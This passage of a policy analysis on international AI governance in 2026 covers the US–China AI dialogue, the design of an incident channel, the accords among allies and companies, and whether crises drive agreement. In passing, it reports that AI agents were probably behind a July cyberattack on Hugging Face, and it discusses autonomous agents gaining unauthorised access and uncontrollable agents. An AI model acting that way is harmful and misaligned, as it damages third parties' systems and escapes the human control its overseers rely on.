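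The states and firms that matter may gain little from forums in which most members have no frontier AI. The group-size model implies that a member with no frontier AI to give up adds nothing to a deal to limit it. American policy seems at first to fit this explanation, since the United States opposes the UN bodies and talks to China directly.

The timing fits this account less well. The United States signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, let the UN resolution pass in August 2025, voted against the panel in February 2026 and signed the New Delhi declaration the same month. Its share of the world's compute barely changed over this period. The return of a president hostile to regulation explains the votes better than the distribution of capability does, though neither explains every signature. Companies do not behave as the account predicts either. Altman and Amodei asked the Council for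 rules. Like the American CFC producers, they may want foreign competitors bound as well.

The other explanation is that members disagree about what the danger is. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, told Goldberg that developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them a powerful technology. The speeches in September 2026 showed a similar range of views. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Brazil's President Lula worried about the power of technology companies and South Korea's President Lee about unequal benefits. Trump promised to encourage AI and not rein it in.

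Disagreement about the danger seems to make texts vague, but states block binding rules when they would lose something by them. In the autonomous weapons talks, about 100 states see the same danger and want to ban or restrict machines that choose whom to kill, yet they could not overcome the objections of states that build such weapons. Governments with very different worries, meanwhile, signed the New Delhi declaration together.

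The texts of 2027 may provide better evidence on this. Dwan sees much more agreement about safety and risk management than there was during the compact negotiations. If she is right and those texts are as weak as the earlier ones, the interests of the leading states are probably the larger problem.

### What wide membership can still contribute

Small forums also have a legitimacy problem. Countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, and the countries most exposed to the consequences have had little say in them. Guterres said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Attendance is a minimal form of participation, but it matters to governments that suspect others of using safety as a pretext to exclude them.

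Gill argues that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards, not just in a few laboratories in the United States and China. In Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, he cites figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. An agreement between the United States and China would do little for a hospital or bank in a country without such a team.

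Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants small states to use their position as customers to set terms for AI developers. She thinks a developer should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to switch off a model it has bought. A small country cannot insist on such terms alone, but many countries buying together might be able to.

The third argument for wide membership is that it could improve later compliance. A limit on chips would need the cooperation of countries such as Malaysia, which host data centres or lie on smuggling routes, and these countries have less reason to enforce rules they had no part in writing. The Cold War record gives this argument only moderate support. Neutral states helped produce the compromise texts of the 1980s, but India and Brazil had seats on the committee that discussed the NPT and were still not persuaded to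 support it.

A large forum that decides by consensus gives every member a veto. It can avoid this by deciding by majority, but its decisions may not bind the members whose restraint it needs. The General Assembly appointed its panel by majority vote over American objections, which it could do because the panel only writes reports. If the Assembly voted by the same margin to limit training runs, the United States could ignore the result.

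### Whether only a crisis would unlock progress

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, argues that better summits cannot solve this problem. In their account, the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' weights and training. International bodies lack the power to enforce rules, companies far outspend regulators, and governments no longer share basic facts. Rapid progress may therefore be possible only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore.

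A crisis could bring this about because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens those who would normally block them, and makes coordination look like a solution. Wilkinson and colleagues do not expect this to happen automatically. It depends on whether people see the event as a shared international threat, whether somebody has recognised authority to act, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. The opportunity also passes as attention moves on.

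After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt conventions on notifying one another of nuclear accidents and helping with the response. But the Soviet Union also agreed to military inspections at talks in Stockholm during those months, so its new leadership may deserve part of the credit for the conventions. The 2008 financial crisis led regulators to write stricter bank rules through a committee that had existed since the 1970s.

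WannaCry, a cyberattack that disrupted hospitals and companies around the world in May 2017, is a weaker example. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with stronger national cyber agencies and clearer norms, but the UN's expert group on cybersecurity failed to reach agreement the next month. The paper treats the Covid pandemic as a cautionary tale. States did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States stayed out. A sudden disaster is not always necessary, since the five powers at Washington in 1921 acted mainly because battleships were expensive.

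The incidents of 2026 are a fairer test than these cases because they happened after the paper appeared. The paper had listed, among possible crises, model failures that expose a gap between assumed and actual human control, and the July attack on Hugging Face fits that description. The attack quickly affected the agenda. The UN panel wrote a brief on it, the Council met ten weeks after it, and Gill says that such incidents prompted the Bridgetown summit. Support for a declaration led by Finland and Norway, which calls for binding international oversight of frontier AI, grew from just over 20 countries in September to 32 in November.

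However, no state with an important veto softened its opposition. The United States rejected global governance at the Council as firmly as it had in New Delhi, and Russia blocked the treaty on autonomous weapons in November. More than four months after the attack, the closest equivalent to the Chernobyl conventions was the planned incident channel between only the United States and China. So far, the incidents suggest that shocks attract attention, but not that they overcome resistance.

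One reply is that the incidents were too small. They exposed files and embarrassed companies but did not kill thousands of people or freeze the banking system. That may well be right, but the argument becomes impossible to refute if its defenders can dismiss every incident that doesn't fit it as too small. Two of the paper's other requirements were also missing, since the United States disputes the UN's authority over AI and the leading states' incentives still diverge.

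The practical advice is sound even if the prediction is wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare treaty texts, define unacceptable risks and agree on who would respond, all before a crisis happens. The Dialogue could do some of this work now, because governments wouldn't have to give anything up today to draft a text for use in an emergency. Without such preparation, a crisis could easily make cooperation harder. When American officials became alarmed about one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they ordered the company to cut off every foreigner, including those from allied countries, rather than convening other governments.

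## US–China talks and small-group arrangements on AI

In 2026 the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI but agreed to regular talks on AI with China. The talks are bilateral, but they bring together the two states where all eleven frontier developers are based, which no UN body has managed to do for a negotiation. Meanwhile, allies and companies have made their own small-group arrangements, nearly all without China.

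### From Geneva to the White House

The US and China agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the new talks began, described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It required little of either government, since neither is known to have planned to hand that decision to a machine and neither can see inside the other's command system.

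The Geneva channel ended with the change of US administration in 2025, and accounts differ on what was wrong with it. Asia Society blames generalist diplomats and White House staff who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests a reason for such a mismatch: China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Better staffing might have made the talks more productive, but a new president could still have ended them.

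Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI. According to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), China announced the talks as a formal outcome of the summit, and its Foreign Ministry spokesman was promoting them by 19 May. Washington did not issue a similar statement at first. By September, the two countries had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

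That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, raised AI during trade consultations in New York. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the two sides discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the exchanges candid and constructive. A few days later Xi visited the White House, and the two governments announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

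### Two accounts of one agreement

Each government published its own text. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The last two rows add what officials said around the same time.

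| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents", which it does not define | For "AI incidents", which it does not define |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
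| Relation to global rules | Dialogue must not drift toward global governance | The UN should have a central role |

The commitments match almost word for word, and the disagreement over vocabulary looks harmless because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied his claim that Xi liked the term.

The difference in the last row could cause more trouble. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a Chinese spokesman who linked the dialogue to AI that benefits everyone and to a fairer global system centred on the UN. Kratsios wrote after the same summit that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". The two governments can meet bilaterally without settling this difference, but it would matter once either wanted to invite anyone else.

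The Chinese text lists AI seventh of eight items, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations and is part of a larger package, so both sides have more to lose by abandoning it, consistent with Oye's argument about linking issues. But linkage can also spread a dispute from one issue to the others. The trade truce runs only two months past its original expiry on 10 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see new American chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relationship.

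The Chinese text also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that an analyst at a Beijing think tank told the Associated Press that such working-level mechanisms suggest an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders getting along.

### What happened in Shenzhen

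In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent said that the November summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they wanted to prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

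Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count their leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump told reporters that having guardrails "at least on a minimal basis" was positive, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

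Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

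Bessent described the understanding in two ways that are not equivalent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision an AI system makes, which would rule out a drone that selects its own target. He then said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved, which would allow a general to order an attack and leave the targets to the drones. The United States was opposing a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in the same week, so Washington probably means the second, narrower version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the understanding but wants a clear definition of which decisions stay with people, because commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

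As with the Lima statement, neither side can check whether the other complies. The promise still goes further than Lima because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, and it shows that both Republican and Democratic administrations will make such promises. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that Washington was tightening its controls on chips and on remote access to them.

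Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and the three presidents met. Putin said afterwards that they broadly agreed on the need to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats. Russia has no leading AI developer, so its presence adds little to a deal on training models, but it would matter for a deal on the use of AI in military command.

### What an incident channel needs

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some commentators have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Setting up a line is easier than getting the information to share over it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a government can pass on only what companies choose to tell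 it. The American government had no such requirement in October, when Jay Clayton's task force was still considering one. The European Union, which has no part in the channel, does require developers selling there to report serious incidents, so it may sometimes have a firmer right than the American government to learn about incidents involving American models.

The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggested one trigger: an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The breach of the Australian government's portal would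 probably meet neither, because Australia is a third country and nobody has reported serious harm. Under Chan's test, the two governments could therefore have had nothing to report through such a channel throughout the summer of 2026.

A low threshold also has a drawback. If each of the eleven frontier developers had one minor breach a month, the channel would carry 132 notices a year, and officials might stop reading them carefully. But they would also get to know their counterparts and learn what an ordinary notice looks like. Officials who have used a channel only for tests are more likely to misjudge the first real message.

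Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government whose systems were hit would most want to know which had happened, and finding out may take days. After the attack on Hugging Face began, nine days passed before OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have seen an attack from American systems, and for those nine days nobody in the United States could have explained it. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety China warns that one side could misread a malfunction as an attack. The two governments would therefore need to use the channel for questions as well as notices, and each would need the power to get quick answers from its companies.

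Each government also needs officials who can respond when the other calls. Asia Society argues that both governments suffer from an "expertise-authority gap", in which the offices that understand frontier models have little power and the powerful offices cannot evaluate the models. Most of the US government's expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Five companies let CAISI test their models, but participation is voluntary and CAISI has no control over releases. The White House pushed out CAISI's new director in April 2026 after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

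The other American candidates have different weaknesses. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward host for talks with China. Treasury Secretary Bessent is close to the president, but his staff is small and has not traditionally worked on AI. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks under high secrecy since April 2024. That experience is valuable but covers only part of the subject.

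China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, several economic ministries, the Foreign Ministry and the security services, and has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate frontier risks. A call from Washington might reach an official who could neither interpret the message nor order a company to act. Beijing left a US call unanswered for political reasons during the 2023 balloon crisis, so even a well-organised channel would depend on the leaders' willingness to use it.

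Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning about a cyberattack might reveal a software flaw that the recipient could exploit, or show how capable an unreleased model is. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement thus applies even to a phone call. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological risks may be easier to discuss, because neither government wants those capabilities to spread to third parties. It considers cyber operations particularly sensitive because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. But nearly all the incidents of 2026 were cyber incidents, so the channel would have to start with one of the hardest subjects. A possible compromise is to limit each notice to a few facts, such as when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether it was intentional and whether it is over.

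### How far the relationship can go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current US–China relations allow. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still considers the dialogue useful as a confidence-building measure that helps both governments understand the risks.

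Several supporters of the talks expect no more from them in the near term than McGuire does. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted the two sides to begin by explaining how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The expert quoted by AI Safety China calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises and exchanges on testing. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman describes a dialogue based on mutual interest because the two sides do not trust each other. Triolo also expected little when reports of the talks first appeared in July. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes his guess that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

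These people disagree with McGuire mainly about what a small step leads to. Sisson thinks a modest agreement could lay the foundation for later ones. Baker's history of nuclear inspections supports her, since strong systems grew out of weak ones, and the 1963 hotline preceded the limits on missiles by nearly a decade. But the Geneva talks were also a modest first step, and they led to one sentence about nuclear weapons and then lapsed. Asia Society expects the next stage to take at least one to two years and to produce several loosely connected arrangements: technical exchanges between expert bodies, political oversight by diplomats and security officials, and a few narrow confidence-building measures. Even on that schedule, the models under discussion would be two or three generations old by the end of the stage.

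If McGuire is right, the limit could also move. The calculation would change if China caught up, or fell so far behind that it gave up hope of doing so, though not necessarily for the better. In 1946, a large American lead in nuclear weapons made both sides less willing to compromise.

### Groups of allies, and China's alternative

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The code asks companies to test their models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, collects companies' own reports on how they do this. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round in 2025. The reports make companies easier to compare, but nobody inspects the companies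 to check that the reports are accurate.

Government AI safety institutes have done more technical work together. In November 2024, institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched an international network in San Francisco. They have jointly tested models to find out how much differences in method change the results. This is useful because an agreement that depends on testing would fail quickly if two competent laboratories reached opposite conclusions about the same model. China was not among the founders, but it has set up a counterpart network of its own technical institutions.

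China's main institutional proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025 and which would probably be based there. The proposal emphasises access to AI for developing countries, which was also governments' top concern in the consultations on the UN's Global Dialogue. This gives it a natural constituency that the G7 lacks. The organization would not by itself restrain any frontier developer, and China's partners would join mainly as users of the technology.

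French President Emmanuel Macron has proposed a different source of leverage, arguing that governments should make the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security a condition of access to their markets. The idea has precedents. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly to keep their export markets. It would suit the European Union, which has no frontier developer but has a large market that American and Chinese developers want to reach. Vaynman and Volpe's proposed cartel works similarly, with access to military AI as the reward.

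Market access gives Europe only limited leverage, though. A company that trains a model for its own research, or for its government, has no European sales to lose. The condition would also fall mostly on American companies, and an administration that already objects to foreign regulation might treat it as a trade barrier. That would test whether the European market is worth more to the companies than access to the United States is to Europe.

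### Agreements among companies

Companies can also be parties to an arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, so the accord covers all five American frontier developers and none of the six Chinese ones. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may also be slow to report problems.

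Earlier that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a more demanding plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Its three steps were outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

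Both companies thus accepted the step that a company can take without relying on its competitors. The second step is harder because each company would have to believe that the others were really slowing down, and an agreement among five rivals to limit output might break competition law unless the government permitted it. Embedded evaluators could help the companies trust each other, because they see the training runs and could tell the other companies whether a promise is being kept, if the companies let them.

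An agreement among American companies would not slow anyone in China, but it could make it easier for the US government to carry out a deal with China, because the government's power to halt training is doubtful. Companies that had already accepted monitors and a common pace would be much easier to bring into a treaty. However, if the voluntary measures look impressive, Congress may see less need to pass the law that a treaty would require.

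### Designs for something larger

Researchers have also proposed more formal institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced systems through an international partnership. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them the computing power and models they need.

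Only the first of these has a close equivalent today, in the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report. The institute network does a small part of the fourth's work. The second and third, which would require leading states to accept oversight or share what they have, do not exist. Ho and colleagues saw difficulties with all four. For example, the Collaborative would have to share the benefits of a dangerous technology without spreading its dangers, and the Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

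Other designs borrow directly from nuclear governance. One is an inspectorate like the IAEA, which would work only if governments opened their data centres to it. Another is a bargain like the NPT's, in which states without the most advanced systems agree not to build them in return for access to the benefits. It would need leading states to share those benefits, and it would invite the complaint made about the NPT for decades, that the states with the technology never keep their side of the bargain. A third is a partnership of allies, who would first agree on rules among themselves. This needs the least agreement and could start soonest, but it excludes the rival whose restraint its members most want.

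Some advocates of private governance conclude that no path to a global arrangement exists, so any restraint will have to come from companies, auditors, insurers and customers. The events of 2026 give this view considerable support. The United States rejects global governance outright, and China has never said how much foreign inspection it would accept. But it is hard to show that no path exists. In 1981 Brady doubted that a broad European conference would ever agree on anything mandatory, yet the Stockholm conference agreed on mandatory measures five years later. Private governance also has trouble with the cases that worry people most, such as a company that leaves the scheme because it is about to win, or a developer that answers to a foreign government.

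### Whether small clubs let rivals in

The nuclear supplier group of the 1970s and the missile regime of the 1980s both began small and grew. Their founding members seem to have mattered more than their size. The nuclear group included the Soviet Union from 1975, and China joined in 2004. The missile regime began with the G7 alone and still doesn't include China. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and China had other reasons to join one and not the other. Still, a government is understandably reluctant to adopt rules its rivals wrote without it, especially if some were aimed at it.

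Most AI groups have begun the way the missile regime did. The G7 process grew when Japan launched a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions in May 2024, but most of the states that joined have no frontier developer and so give up nothing by joining. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, exists partly to keep sensitive technology from China. If China's organisation attracts the countries that use Chinese models, each side could end up with its own testing standards, and a company might have to prove a model safe twice because neither side recognises the other's rules.

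Keeping dangerous capabilities away from everyone else, the aim that worked for nuclear exports, has the best chance of bringing the United States and China into one group. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics for the dialogue. Both governments would lose if terrorists could use a model to design a pathogen, and neither would gain an advantage over the other by preventing it. Britain, France and a few other countries with relevant expertise could join later without changing the bargain much.

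Open-weight models are the main obstacle to such a suppliers' group. Chinese companies have won foreign users by releasing these models, so a promise to withhold dangerous ones would hurt them more than it would hurt American companies that mostly sell access. Brookings lists open-source models among the questions the dialogue has to address, along with chip controls and China's access to American models. Beijing is reportedly interested in restricting foreign access to its best models, which may make an agreement easier.

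The United States could also prevent the dialogue from widening, since Kratsios has said that it must not lead to global governance and the administration has also asked the G20 to leave AI alone. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. An easier experiment would be to invite Chinese evaluators to one of the institute network's joint tests, using a model that is already public, so neither side would have to reveal anything about its best systems.
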